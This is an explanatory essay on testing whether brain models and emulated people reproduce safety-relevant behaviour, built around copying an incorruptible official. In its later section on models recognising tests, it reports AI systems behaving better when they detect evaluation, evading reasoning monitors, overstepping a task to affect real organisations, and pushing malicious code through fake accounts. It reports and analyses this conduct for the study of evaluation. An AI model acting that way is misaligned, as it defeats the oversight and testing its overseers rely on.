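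Slow changes are also hard to test. Each of Shiu's simulations covered one second, and the worm experiment measured responses over 30 seconds. If an experimenter silenced a neuron for a month, the animal might learn to manage without it. *Connectomes*, a 2026 review, describes a connectome simulation as a twin of the wiring in a single state, not of a living brain that changes with experience. Such a model could correctly predict the first minute after an intervention but fail to predict the following week.

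Human brains are the hardest to test this way. Optogenetics requires genetically altering neurons and getting light to them. Zanichelli and colleagues also expect recordings of single cells to cover only a small part of larger brains for the foreseeable future. Doctors can alter a person's brain activity with drugs, magnetic pulses or implanted electrodes, but these affect very large numbers of cells at once. The ministry could compare the official with her model after a sleepless night or a dose of a common sedative, but it couldn't silence a few hundred of her neurons to find out which ones she needs to refuse a bribe.

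## Do models trained on brain and behaviour data hold up in new situations?

Researchers could scan the official's brain while she watches films and collect every decision she has signed, although they can't silence a few hundred of her neurons. Learned models are trained on data like these. Their developers usually report how well a model predicts data held out of training. How much that score tells us about unfamiliar situations depends on how different the held-out data were from the training data. Predicting another ten minutes of the same recording is an easy test, predicting data from a new animal is harder, and predicting data from a new kind of task is harder still.

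### Training and scoring

Researchers fit a learned model to one part of the data and score its predictions on the part they set aside. They need to compare that score with a baseline, the score of a crude method such as always predicting a neuron's average activity. They also need to compare it with the noise ceiling, the best score any model could get given that the measured activity or behaviour varies even when the conditions are the same.

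If a mouse watches the same film clip twice, a neuron in its visual cortex will respond somewhat differently the second time. The part of the response that repeats is called the signal, and the rest is noise. A model that receives only the film can predict the signal at best. When researchers average the responses to N showings, a perfect model's predictions would correlate with that average at

r_max = √( S / (S + σ²/N) )

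Here S is the variance of the signal and σ² is the variance of the noise in a single showing.

Suppose S is 36 and σ² is 64. With one showing, the ceiling is √(36/100), or 0.60. If a model's predictions correlate with the recording at 0.42, researchers divide by the ceiling and report a normalised correlation of 0.70. The square of 0.70 is 0.49, so the model accounts for 49 per cent of the explainable variance, but only 18 per cent of the total variance. These figures all describe the same model, so readers need to check which one a paper gives.

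Normalising makes studies easier to compare. If the researchers had averaged four showings, the ceiling would have been 0.83 and the same model would have scored 0.58, which is still 0.70 after normalising.

A second recording also contains noise, so its correlation with the first is below the true ceiling for a model. In this example, two single recordings would correlate at only 0.36. The model's correlation with a recording is higher than that, at 0.42, even though it misses half the signal.

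Some neurons respond so unreliably that there is almost no signal to predict, and researchers often leave them out. *A simplified minimodel of visual cortical neurons* recorded 29,608 neurons in six mice, showed 500 test images ten times each, and analysed only the 14,504 neurons that responded reliably. This is reasonable, but the scores describe fewer than half of the recorded neurons.

The calculation also counts anything that changes between repeats, including hunger and fatigue, as noise. If the official would accept a bribe on one evening in fifty because she was exhausted, a model that never accepted one could still reach the ceiling for her average behaviour.

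### A model of the mouse's visual cortex

Wang, Fahey and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation model of neural activity predicts response to new stimulus types*, recorded about 135,000 neurons in the visual cortex of 14 awake mice. A foundation model is a large network, trained on broad data, that others can adapt to many tasks. Their model has four parts. The first uses eye tracking to work out what image reaches the mouse's retina. The second represents the mouse's running speed and pupil size, which reflect how alert it is. The third, called the core, is by far the most complex and converts all this into visual features. The fourth combines these features to predict each neuron's activity.

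Wang and colleagues trained the core on about 66,000 neurons from eight of the mice, using more than 900 minutes of responses to natural videos. Then they froze the core and tested it on four new mice. For each new mouse they fitted only the other three parts, using 4 to 76 minutes of video. As a control, they trained complete models from scratch on the same data.

With the shared core, the models needed less than 30 minutes of data to pass a normalised correlation of 0.65 on new videos for every mouse. The controls needed more than 60 minutes. Much of what the core had learned from the first eight mice therefore applied to other mice.

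Wang and colleagues also tested the models on kinds of stimulus that they had not used to train any part of the model, namely still photographs and four artificial patterns (drifting striped patches, flashing dots, moving noise and fields of moving dots). The models with the shared core beat the controls on every kind. On the striped patches, the shared-core models passed 0.55 after training on 16 minutes of natural video, whereas the controls needed more than an hour.

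The new patterns were harder to predict, though. With about an hour of training, the controls scored about 0.65 on natural videos but only about 0.55 on the striped patches. Squaring these scores gives about 42 and 30 per cent of the explainable variance.

The model also reproduced a classic measurement, the angle of stripe or edge that each neuron prefers. Among the 11 per cent of neurons that were strongly selective in the model, the typical difference between mouse and model was 4 degrees. With a looser cut-off, which still included only 43 per cent of neurons, it was 7 degrees.

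In all of these tests, a mouse with its head held still looked at a screen. Wang and colleagues describe their work as a model of parts of the visual system under passive viewing. Their results are good evidence that the model can predict responses to unfamiliar patterns, but they don't show how well it would predict responses in a mouse that was searching for food or running from a cat.

### Forecasting a fish's brain activity

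*ZAPBench* (Lueckmann, Immer and colleagues, 2025) tests how well models forecast neural activity. The data come from 71,721 neurons of one larval zebrafish, recorded for two hours while it saw nine kinds of visual scene. A model receives either about four seconds or about four minutes of activity and forecasts the next half minute. Its score is the average absolute difference between forecast and recording, so lower is better.

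Lueckmann and colleagues compared models with two baselines. One predicts that each neuron will continue at its recent average. The other predicts the neuron's average response to earlier appearances of the same scene. Most models beat both on overall averages. But when models received only four seconds of activity and had to forecast the end of the half minute, only 53 of 120 runs beat the second baseline.

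When models received four minutes of activity, one of the simplest forecast activity about as well as the best. It predicts each neuron only from that neuron's own past, so silencing one cell in the model could never affect another. Because a model can forecast a brain's activity fairly well without representing any circuit, a good forecast is poor evidence that it would predict the effects of an intervention.

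Lueckmann and colleagues tested the models in a new situation by keeping one of the nine scenes out of training. A model that relied on information about the scene did badly because it had never been trained on that one. The model that processed three-dimensional video of the whole brain kept its lead only when forecasting a single step, about a second ahead. All the data come from one fish, so the benchmark can't show whether any model works on another.

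Nobody knows the performance ceiling for this task. The fish's brain never returns to exactly the same state, so researchers have no true repeats from which to estimate it. A model that beat every baseline could be close to that ceiling or far below it.

The scoring rule can also favour unrealistic forecasts. Suppose a neuron's activity is 10 at a random tenth of moments and zero otherwise. A forecast of constant zero activity has an average error of 1. A simulation in which the neuron is active just as often, but at independent random moments, has an average error of 1.8. The simulation gets a worse score even though it is much more like the real cell. Lueckmann and colleagues acknowledge that their measure captures little about the distribution of activity, and suggest adding measures of realism.

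### Predicting human brain scans

Researchers usually cannot record thousands of single neurons across a healthy person's brain, so models of human brains mostly use functional MRI (fMRI) scans, which track blood oxygen, a slow and indirect sign of activity in large groups of neurons. *A foundation model of vision, audition, and language for in-silico neuroscience* (d'Ascoli, Rapin and colleagues, 2026) describes TRIBE v2, a model from Meta. It passes video, sound and text through existing AI models, then converts their internal activity into a predicted scan.

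TRIBE v2 was trained on about 450 hours of brain scans from 25 people and tested on another 695 people. It beat a simpler, linear baseline on every dataset. The baseline used the same features from the same AI models, so TRIBE v2's advantage didn't come only from those features.

Without retraining, TRIBE v2 predicted the average response of new groups better than most individual members' scans did. In the dataset with the clearest recordings, its correlation with the group average was close to 0.4, about twice that of the median person. This is less impressive than it sounds, because a model can beat individual scans without containing any information about how people differ. Suppose the response that everyone shares has a variance of 1, individual differences add 1, and noise adds 4. One person's scan would then correlate with the shared response at 1/√6, or 0.41. A model that produced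 only the shared response, with an error of variance 1, would correlate with it at 1/√2, or 0.71.

After further training on up to an hour of a person's brain scans, TRIBE v2 predicted that person's brain responses two to four times as well as a linear model trained from scratch. This is useful evidence about responses to films and stories, but not about the person's decisions.

The team also recreated classic experiments inside the model. The model correctly identified regions that respond to faces, places, bodies and written words, even though the experiments flashed single pictures and its training data were largely films and podcasts. These are textbook results, so a less familiar study makes a better test. *Can a Neural Encoding Model Replicate an fMRI Visualization Study?* (Nasirzadeh Orang and While, 2026) used the model to repeat an experiment in which people looked at bubble charts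 and three-dimensional surface charts. The model got the direction right for 11 of the 14 effects reported in the original study, mostly in regions that process vision.

Someone tossing a coin for each effect would get 11 or more right about 3 per cent of the time, so the result is probably not luck, though effects in neighbouring regions may not be independent. Counting reported effects also misses false alarms, where the model predicts a difference that the human study did not find.

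A model can predict brain scans well by using a shortcut. *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms* (Toneva, 2026) describes language models trained only on written text that could predict activity in brain regions that process the sounds of speech. Longer written words tend to have more sounds, and the models were representing word length. When Toneva's group removed that information from a model, it could no longer predict activity in the auditory cortex. They found the shortcut because neuroscientists already understand the auditory cortex fairly well. A shortcut would be much harder to notice in brain regions involved in decisions such as whether to take a bribe.

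Meta's announcement, *Introducing TRIBE v2* (2026), calls the model "a digital twin of human neural activity". The paper is more careful, saying that TRIBE v2 treats the brain as a passive observer and does not model a brain that produces behaviour. The model also leaves out touch, smell and balance. Even a perfect score on this task would leave the ministry's main question open, because the model predicts brain activity in a person who is watching a film and has no choices to make.

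### Predicting human choices

Centaur, a language model that Marcel Binz and colleagues presented in *Nature* in 2025, predicts people's choices directly. Its developers trained it on participants' decisions in a large collection of psychology experiments (Serre and Pavlick, 2025, *From Prediction to Understanding*). Given a description of a task in ordinary language and a participant's choices so far, it predicts the next choice. It predicted the choices of people left out of the training data better than older cognitive models did, and it also worked on variations of the tasks that it had not encountered.

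According to Serre and Pavlick, critics found that Centaur's predictions often differ from what people do in well-known experiments. The critics also found that it sometimes predicts choices accurately without information about the task, by relying on statistical patterns in the sequence of choices.

For example, people in an experiment might choose between two slot machines a hundred times and stay with the same machine on 80 per cent of turns. A program that always predicts a repeat would be right 80 per cent of the time without any information about what the machines pay. If the experimenter then told people to pick the machine that paid less, most would change their choices at once, and the program would fail to predict the change.

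People do tend to repeat their earlier choices, and a good model of human choices should use this tendency. The finding is a problem for Centaur only if the model relies on such patterns instead of the task. Researchers can check this by removing or swapping the task description and measuring how far the score falls, or by changing the instructions so that people would choose differently and seeing whether the model does too. Any model of the official needs the same check.

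Centaur's internal activity also became more similar to human brain scans after training on choices. This is weak evidence of a shared mechanism because, as Toneva's example shows, a model can match a scan through something as superficial as word length.

### Accuracy about a population and about one person

Centaur's test on new participants measures how well it predicts people in general. Developers can also give a language model an interview with one person, or that person's letters, and ask it to answer as that person would. A set of these copies can reproduce a population's overall opinions and still be wrong about the individuals in it.

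Suppose that 900 out of 1,000 officials would refuse a certain bribe and 100 would take it. Three sets of copies might perform as follows:

| Copies | Predicted to refuse | Officials predicted correctly | Bribe-takers identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each refuses at random, 90% of the time | 90% | 82% | About 10 of 100 |
| All refuse | 100% | 90% | 0 of 100 |
| Informed by each official's interview | 90% | 92% | 60 of 100 |

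The random copies match the population exactly without using any information about individuals. The copies that always refuse are right about 90 per cent of officials but identify none of the corrupt ones. The informed copies are much more useful than either, but by the usual measure they are only two percentage points better than the copies that always refuse.

Accuracy about one person therefore needs its own baseline, such as a typical colleague's answers, and an allowance for the person's inconsistency. Suppose the official answers a long questionnaire twice, two weeks apart, and gives the same answer 80 per cent of the time. If her copy matches 68 per cent of her answers, its developers might divide 68 by 80 and report a score of 85 per cent. But if a typical colleague's answers match hers 64 per cent of the time, the colleague would score 80 per cent on the same scale. Most of the copy's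 score would then reflect what she has in common with her colleagues.

The developers could also build a second copy from another official's interview and test it against the first official's answers. If it did nearly as well as the copy built from her own interview, her interview had contributed very little. Even if her own copy did much better on a questionnaire, that advantage would apply only to similar questions. A model trained on a diary may likewise fail when asked about an event the diary leaves out.

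### Making models disagree

Researchers often choose test data at random from the same source as the training data. This is a poor way to compare good models, because good models will agree on nearly all of it. In *Controversial Stimuli*, Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2020) give the example of a network that learns to tell pets from wild animals. Owners tend to photograph pets with phones, while professionals photograph wild animals with better cameras, so the network could learn to recognise the camera. Testing it on more photographs from the same source would not reveal the problem, and it might even score higher than a network that used the animals' shapes, as people do.

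Golan and colleagues instead searched for controversial stimuli, which are inputs that make rival models give different answers. They used nine models that recognised handwritten digits, all trained on the same images. To find a picture that model A would classify as a 7 and model B as a 3, they gave each candidate picture a score:

c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

Here p_A(7) is the probability, according to model A, that the picture contains a 7. If A gives 0.95 for a 7 and 0.05 for a 3, while B gives 0.90 for a 3 and 0.10 for a 7, the score is 0.90. If B also favours a 7 and gives only 0.02 for a 3, the score is at most 0.02. Golan and colleagues started from random noise and used a program to adjust the pixels step by step to raise the score. They kept pictures that scored at least 0.75.

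They showed 720 of these pictures and 100 ordinary digits to 30 people, who rated how likely it was that each digit was present. When both models had learned only to sort images into categories, the pictures often looked meaningless to people, even though each model assigned a different digit with high confidence, such as a 3 and a 7. The model that best predicted people's ratings had instead learned what images of each digit look like, and it checked which digit could best account for the picture. In a second experiment, with small photographs of objects, a model that combined the two approaches did best. No model fully explained people's answers in either experiment.

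These models were all very accurate on ordinary images, but their accuracy there gave little indication of how they would behave on strange ones. The result shows that models with similar test scores can differ greatly in how well they imitate people outside the training data. It concerns simple recognition tasks and doesn't prove that the human brain works like the winning model.

Golan, Schütt and Kriegeskorte developed the argument in a 2026 review, *Making models disagree to learn how brains compute*. According to the Kriegeskorte Lab's *New Publication* (2026), the review connects the method to Bayesian optimal experimental design, in which researchers choose the experiment expected to most reduce uncertainty about which model is right. If two models of the official both predict that she will refuse a certain offer, seeing her refuse does little to show which model is right, just as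 realistic walking did little to distinguish right fly models from wrong ones.

Kriegeskorte says in the Zuckerman Institute's *Why are Scientists Looking to Provoke Disagreement Among AI Models* that "we usually find that all our current models are wrong", but that some are less wrong than others and suggest where to look next. Kriegeskorte adds that the approach need not be limited to vision.

A related method uses a single model to design the test. In *Functional bipartite invariance in mouse primary visual cortex receptive fields*, researchers trained a network on a mouse's responses to 5,100 photographs, used it to create new images, and showed those images to the mouse while recording from the same neurons. The recordings test whether the model can predict responses to images unlike any it was trained on.

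Controversial stimuli can't expose an error that all the models share. If two models of the official both learned that she refuses when there are witnesses, they would make the same prediction about a private offer, so a search for disagreements would miss that case. It therefore helps to compare models built in very different ways, such as one trained on her letters and another on her brain scans.

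### Is prediction enough?

The Transmitter's *Future of AI brain models sparks debate* (2026) reports that several teams are spending tens of millions of dollars on foundation models of the brain, hoping the models will keep improving with more data, as language models have. On 11 November 2026 *The Journal of Neuroscience* published a debate between Patrick Mineault and Bing Wen Brunton, who co-wrote the study of the worm's brain in a fly's body. They debated whether models that predict brain activity will also help explain how the brain works, and whether that would require modelling the body.

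Some evidence suggests that models can uncover real structure by learning to predict. The Transmitter's *Why neural foundation models work* argues that different animals doing the same thing have similar patterns of activity across many neurons, so a model can learn patterns that apply to all of them. This would explain why the core of the mouse model worked for new mice. Wang and colleagues also found that the numbers their model had learned for each neuron contained information about anatomy, even though the model wasn't trained on anatomical data. A simple classifier used those numbers to sort neurons into 11 anatomical types with 32 per cent accuracy, compared with 9 per cent by chance.

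Serre and Pavlick think such matches with anatomy don't explain how the circuits compute anything. The Brown Daily Herald (2026) quotes Pavlick as saying, "You can't explain one black box with another black box". Serre and Pavlick cite an experiment in which researchers trained a network on simulated orbits that followed Newton's laws. The network predicted the orbits very accurately but failed on related physics problems, which suggests that it had not learned the laws. They also cite Ptolemy's astronomy, which predicted the planets' positions well from a false theory of how they move.

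The orbit example is the more worrying of the two for anyone who hopes that more data will solve the problem, because the network missed a simple rule that had generated every training example. But one network's failure doesn't show that all such training will fail, and Serre and Pavlick accept that language models represent some real grammatical structure. They want researchers to study the computations inside these models and use them to suggest experiments on brains.

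The Transmitter's *Breaking the jar* argues that the body inevitably shapes how the brain functions. *Why neural foundation models work* argues that learning this influence from data, though perhaps possible, would probably be impractical because the influence depends on attention, the state of the body and perhaps a lifetime of experience. TRIBE v2 has no body, and the mouse model includes only eye position, running and pupil size.

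Many uses of a model don't require an explanation. An essay in The Transmitter cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins extremely well but doesn't offer a theory that a person could reason with. Serre and Pavlick name several medical uses in which accurate prediction matters most, including detecting early signs of depression and controlling devices that help people walk after a spinal injury. A researcher could also use TRIBE v2 to decide which brain-scan experiment to run. In each case the new data should resemble the training data, and someone will usually discover a mistake. For example, a researcher would see TRIBE v2's errors by comparing its predictions with the real scan.

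A model must represent cause and effect correctly if someone plans to change the system or use the model in conditions it was not trained on. *Why neural foundation models work* suggests that doctors could use such models to decide which neurons to stimulate to move a brain out of a diseased state, without anyone understanding how the models work. This may be possible, but the model would have to predict the effects of stimulation correctly, and recordings of untreated brains may not contain that information. Detecting when a patient's tremor is about to start is much easier because it doesn't require predicting those effects.

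A network might get the causes right, and so predict the effect of every intervention correctly, even if nobody can interpret it. That would be enough for the doctor, but the doctor can check the predictions only for interventions that someone has tried. For the rest, it would help to know how the network reaches its predictions. The ministry could use a purely predictive model to forecast how many routine contracts the official will sign next month, since it will soon learn whether the forecast was right. It couldn't check in the same way whether the model took an untraceable bribe, because the bribe would be designed to leave no record.

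## What would show that safety-relevant behaviour has been reproduced?

The ministry can make up for the missing records by staging untraceable bribes itself, since it will know about every offer it arranges. It then has to decide how many refusals are enough and what else to test. It may also hope to skip some of the testing, reasoning that a model built like a human brain should behave like a decent person.

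### Would a brain-like system be safe?

Mineault and colleagues argue that evolution shaped the brain to put strong constraints on behaviour, so that people could learn from a society and take part in it. A system that copies enough of the brain may inherit those constraints. They add that if a detailed brain simulation did go wrong, it might go wrong in human ways, which people would at least have some experience of dealing with.

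Mineault and colleagues suppose that only a small proportion of the systems that could behave intelligently would behave safely around people. They argue that brain recordings, a body, a connectome and knowledge of cause and effect each rule out some of the possible systems, and that those that remain may be safer on average.

Whether systems that match brain data are safer depends on which candidates the data rule out. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 possible systems are safe, and that brain data eliminate 9,000. If 90 of the safe ones survive, the safe proportion rises from 1 to 9 per cent, a big improvement, but most of the remaining systems are still unsafe. If the data have nothing to do with safety, about 10 safe ones survive and the proportion stays at 1 per cent. Recordings of people watching films might eliminate thousands of systems that model vision badly without eliminating any that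 are corrupt. Nobody has measured these proportions, and Mineault and colleagues themselves say that the premise needs careful examination.

People are not reliably safe. Mineault and colleagues mention war, bias and the frequent failure to cooperate across social boundaries. They doubt that copying an admirable person, such as Gandhi, would solve the problem, because a copy that gets physical details wrong or has different experiences may behave differently, much as identical twins can lead very different lives. They recommend copying selected properties instead, such as robust perception and the ability to cooperate. This might avoid some human vices, but it gives up a major advantage of copying a person. There would be no original to compare the system with, because no living person has human perception and sociability without greed.

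Human restraint also depends on surroundings. The official works among auditors, colleagues and courts, and her refusals are evidence of how her brain behaves in that setting. If the ministry runs a copy of her brain in a data centre, it will have to recreate the auditors and courts or find out how the copy behaves without them.

### Fidelity tests for an emulated person

In *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, Linssen and Koene (2025) of the Carboncopies Foundation propose how to test a copy of a particular person. They assume that human emulation will one day work, and define fidelity as the degree to which the emulation's characteristics correspond to the person's.

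Some of Linssen and Koene's tests examine the simulated network. Evaluators would compare how often neurons fire, how their spikes are spaced, how closely cells synchronise and how the network responds to stimuli. Other tests come from psychology, such as the Stroop test, in which a person sees the word "red" printed in green and has to name the ink colour. Linssen and Koene also list tests of planning, memory, language and social understanding, and suggest asking about private memories and testing the person's professional skills.

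The emulation's test scores should match the person's, even where those are low. If the person had dyslexia, the emulation should have it too. Linssen and Koene also want evaluators to check the tests themselves, for instance by splitting a test in two and comparing the halves, or by running versions of the emulation with different time steps. Too long a step can artificially synchronise the firing of simulated neurons.

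They acknowledge that no agreed set of tests exists, that nobody knows which scores would be adequate, and that even a comprehensive set would be necessary but not sufficient. The tests leave a wide gap for safety. Most of them measure ability, and someone who takes bribes can name ink colours as quickly as someone who doesn't. The person taking them also knows that an examiner is watching.

The timing of the tests is also a problem. Linssen and Koene expect that leaving a biological body will change a person's personality, needs and goals. They therefore suggest giving the first tests immediately after the upload, to separate copying errors from later adjustment. This is a sensible way to find copying errors, but the ministry would employ the emulation after it had adjusted, and would have to test it again then.

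### Five quantities to measure

To test safety, the ministry has to measure what the official and her model do when they have a reason to misbehave. Five quantities would cover much of what it wants to know. The best reference data for each would come from the official herself. Data on other people are useful too, because a match between her and the model means little if almost everybody behaves the same way.

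Honesty when lying pays is the easiest to measure. In a common experiment, people roll a die in private and receive money according to the number they report. *Lies in Disguise* (Fischbacher and Föllmi-Heusi, 2013) estimated that 39 per cent of participants were completely honest and that about 20 per cent lied as much as they could. Judging one person's honesty takes a long series of reports, because any single report could be true. If the official reports 200 rolls and higher numbers pay more, the expected average for honest reports is 3.5, with a standard error of about 0.12. An average of 4 would be very unlikely to occur by chance. The ministry could give the model the same 200-roll test.

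Restraint when unobserved is the difference between how often someone misbehaves when she expects to get away with it and how often she does so when she expects to be caught. Covert integrity tests, in which an investigator poses as a contractor, could supply the official's figures. *Civic Honesty Around the Globe* (Cohn, Maréchal and colleagues, 2019) describes a similar test on strangers, in which researchers handed in more than 17,000 supposedly lost wallets at front desks in 40 countries. Staff contacted the owner in about 40 per cent of cases if the wallet held no money and 51 per cent if it did, so the temptation seems to have had the opposite effect from the one most people would expect. Rates also ranged from 14 to 76 per cent between countries, so figures for an average person would be a poor substitute for the official's own.

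To test response to correction, the ministry could record how often the model stops when a supervisor overrules it, whether it repeats the mistake and whether it hides the repetition. Linssen and Koene's list includes a card-sorting test that measures how readily people change strategy when the feedback changes. That test has published norms, but it measures the ability to adapt, and an adaptable official can still resent being overruled. Her personnel file would be more relevant, though the ministry would have to collect the same data on her colleagues to learn how much officials vary. Some of the test orders should be improper, because a model that obeyed every order would also obey a corrupt minister.

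People's behaviour under stress is hard to predict from their behaviour when calm. In Stanley Milgram's 1963 obedience experiment, 26 of 40 people kept giving what they believed were electric shocks, up to the maximum, when an experimenter told them to continue. Students Milgram asked beforehand had expected almost nobody to do so. For the official, the natural test is to compare her decisions when rested with her decisions after a sleepless night or under a tight deadline. A learned model can be tested only on the deadline, unless its developers have modelled fatigue.

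Testing whether a model remains stable after long learning requires reference data collected over years. Roberts and DelVecchio (2000) combined studies that measured the same people's personality traits about seven years apart. The correlation between the two measurements was about 0.54 for people of college age and about 0.74 for people between 50 and 70. So people change, and a model that stayed exactly the same would be unlike them. An emulation that runs at five times normal speed is harder to test, because it completes ten years of work in two, and no one can yet compare it with the official as she will be in ten years. The ministry could only check whether it had drifted further than people like her usually do.

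The more faithful model won't always do better on these measurements. Suppose the official gives in to one offer in 200 when she is exhausted, and the model never does. The ministry would welcome that difference, but it also suggests that something other than her reasons is producing the model's refusals. If so, her record is a poorer guide to what the model will do in untested conditions.

### How many refusals are enough?

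Suppose that the model accepts a bribe with probability p, independently each time. The chance that it refuses n offers in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest p that is still reasonably compatible with n refusals, statisticians set this chance to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 refusals and no acceptances, the 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3 per cent, which would still allow 3,000 accepted bribes in a million offers. To lower the bound to one in a million, the ministry would need three million refusals and no acceptances.

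In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined the same problem for software that people's lives depend on. Some flight-control systems are required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Demonstrating this by testing would take on the order of a billion hours without a failure, or more than 100,000 years. They also showed that if an engineer who knows almost nothing about a program beforehand sees it run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another t hours without failing is about even. Other evidence, such as good development practice or the record of similar programs, adds some confidence, but they concluded that it couldn't add enough to establish such a low failure rate.

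The official herself would do badly by this standard. Her dozen refusals give an upper bound of 22 per cent on how often she would fail to refuse (the approximation 3/n, which is rough for small n, gives 25 per cent). Her ministry trusts her anyway, because it knows something about people in general, has heard her reasons and could send her to prison. An emulation that shared her causal dynamics might deserve some of that trust, but a model trained on her letters has a weaker claim to it.

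The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the ministry writes 20 scenarios and produces 50 versions of each by changing names and sums. If the model treats all the versions of a scenario alike, the ministry has really run 20 trials, and the bound is about 14 per cent instead of 0.3. In less extreme cases, statisticians estimate the effective number of trials as

n_eff = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

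where m is the number of versions per scenario and ρ is the correlation between the answers to them. With a correlation of only 0.2, the 1,000 trials are worth about 93. Restoring a saved emulation and making the same offer again adds very little, since it may simply repeat its answer.

The bound also does not apply to offers unlike those in the tests. If 1 per cent of real offers are of a kind that the ministry never staged, the model could have a perfect test record and still accept all of them, which would be 10,000 bribes in a million offers. Contractors will look for an offer that works rather than choose one at random, and anyone who steals a copy of the model can try thousands of offers on it in private before making the real one.

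### When the model recognises a test

Current AI systems show how hard it can be to make a test resemble real use. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports the company's safety tests on its newest models, and Mowshowitz (2026) reviews the results in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. On most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model pursues the aims its developers intended, GPT-6.2 Astra scored about the same as its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra. But it showed more signs of detecting that it was being tested, and in some tests it was better at evading monitors that read its written reasoning.

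Mowshowitz expects tests to become more misleading as models improve, and so takes unchanged scores as a sign that developers are falling behind. That is plausible, but signs that a model is aware of being tested don't prove that it behaved better because of that awareness. To find out, researchers would have to make the same test look more or less artificial and see whether the model's behaviour changed. In a September correction to its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added that an absence of observed failures does not establish that the model is reliable in other settings.

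Tests can miss a problem even when the model recognises only some of them. Suppose the ministry's model recognises 90 per cent of staged offers and refuses them all, but accepts 1 per cent of the offers it does not recognise as staged. In 1,000 tests it would fail to recognise about 100, and there is a 37 per cent chance that it would refuse all 100. The ministry would then calculate that the model accepts less than 0.3 per cent of bribes, when the true figure in use is 1 per cent.

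Tests are much better at revealing failures than at ruling them out. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) describes a test that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran on the company's model Claude Mythos 5. The model had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given it internet access, and it ran without the cyber safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general-release models. In 9 of 43 runs, it went beyond the task in ways that affected real people and organisations. If the runs were independent, the true rate under those conditions was probably between about 11 and 35 per cent, so 43 runs were enough to show that it was too high.

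Good behaviour is harder to explain. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being evaluated. The ministry faces the same uncertainty when its model refuses a staged bribe. An emulation of the official might be even harder to fool, because it would know it was an emulation and could guess that somebody was checking it.

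Developers combine test results with other evidence. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment. It claims, among other things, that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. The evidence for the second claim includes tests of the models themselves, experience with earlier models, and experiments with deliberately bad training. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

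Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The review was fairly light and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions.

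Anthropic's report makes separate claims about what the models can do (hidden capabilities) and what they would choose to do (misalignment). The ministry could use this distinction, because it is easier to check that a model cannot approve a contract worth more than €5,000 than that it would never choose to approve a corrupt one.

### Changes that leave the tested range

That evidence no longer applies once the ministry raises the limit. New powers change the temptations as well as the possible damage, because contractors will offer larger bribes for a bridge contract than for an order of office supplies. The official's record covers only the contracts she was allowed to sign, so it doesn't show how she would behave if she could sign every contract in the country, as her copy might.

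A copy can also run at a different speed, and Linssen and Koene think changing the speed would be almost trivial given enough computing power. At 100 times normal speed, an hour's wait for a colleague's reply would feel like four days. The emulation would spend most of its working life alone, and an auditor who looked in every Friday would seem to come about once every two years. We would learn little from a test at normal speed about how the official's mind copes with this isolation.

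Identical copies make the same mistakes in identical situations. Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a new kind of fraud will deceive any given official. Among 1,000 officials who judge independently, it would deceive about 10. With 1,000 identical copies of one official in identical situations, there is a 99 per cent chance that it would deceive none of them and a 1 per cent chance that it would deceive them all. The expected number deceived is 10 in both cases, so a test that measures only the average failure rate can't distinguish them.

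Lacking a body could make the official's emulation either more or less honest. It has no mortgage and can't be sent to prison in the ordinary way, so it has less to gain from a bribe and less to fear. It may also lack the racing heart and poor sleep she had the last time she was tempted. If those reactions helped her refuse, the emulation needs a simulated body that produces them.

Of the possible changes to an emulation, a ministry might notice editing least. Linssen and Koene note that an operator could replace every neuron of one type with a version that takes less computing power or is more detailed, even one brain region at a time, while the emulation was running. They also expect operators to compete on price, which would give operators a reason to make such edits. After an edit, the earlier test results apply to a different model. The operator would therefore have to rerun the tests,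 including the slow tests of stability, as software developers do after every change.

Each of these changes takes the model outside the conditions it was validated under, and some of them interact. For example, a fast emulation with a wrong learning rule will drift further in a month than a slow one with the same flaw. The ministry could test one change at a time, starting with small ones, but it would still have no human data to compare with a mind running at 100 times normal speed.

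### Could the tests themselves do harm?

The calculations so far leave out any harm that the trials might do to the emulation. If the emulation is conscious, three million staged bribes lasting an hour each would amount to about 342 years of experience. Researchers would also have to cause it stress to test how it behaves under stress, and deceive it to test its restraint when it believes no one is watching. Restoring it from a saved copy after each trial would erase whatever it had experienced since the copy was made.

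The official might agree to all this before the scan, but the emulation would be the one to undergo it. Linssen and Koene note that people disagree about what moral status an emulation would have and which capacities would confer it. They suggest that a suffering emulation might ask its operator to end the simulation and destroy the back-ups, and that the law should settle who is liable for defects in the copy.

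In *Faithful simulation* (2016), Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, imagined asking an advanced AI to scan a human brain and run it accurately enough that the result was not insane. A small systematic error in how the AI modelled serotonin, for example, might turn the person into a psychopath. The AI could look for such errors by running millions of trial brains for ten seconds each, but this might create millions of people and kill them ten seconds later.

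Yudkowsky would prefer to validate smaller circuits. The AI would check its simulated neurons and synapses in pieces of tissue up to about two cortical columns (small vertical blocks of cortex), and infer from these that the whole brain would be faithful. This would be far less likely to create anyone who could suffer. But feedback makes this inference from parts to whole very unreliable. Yudkowsky points out that it could fail if errors too small to matter in any one synapse all point in the same direction.

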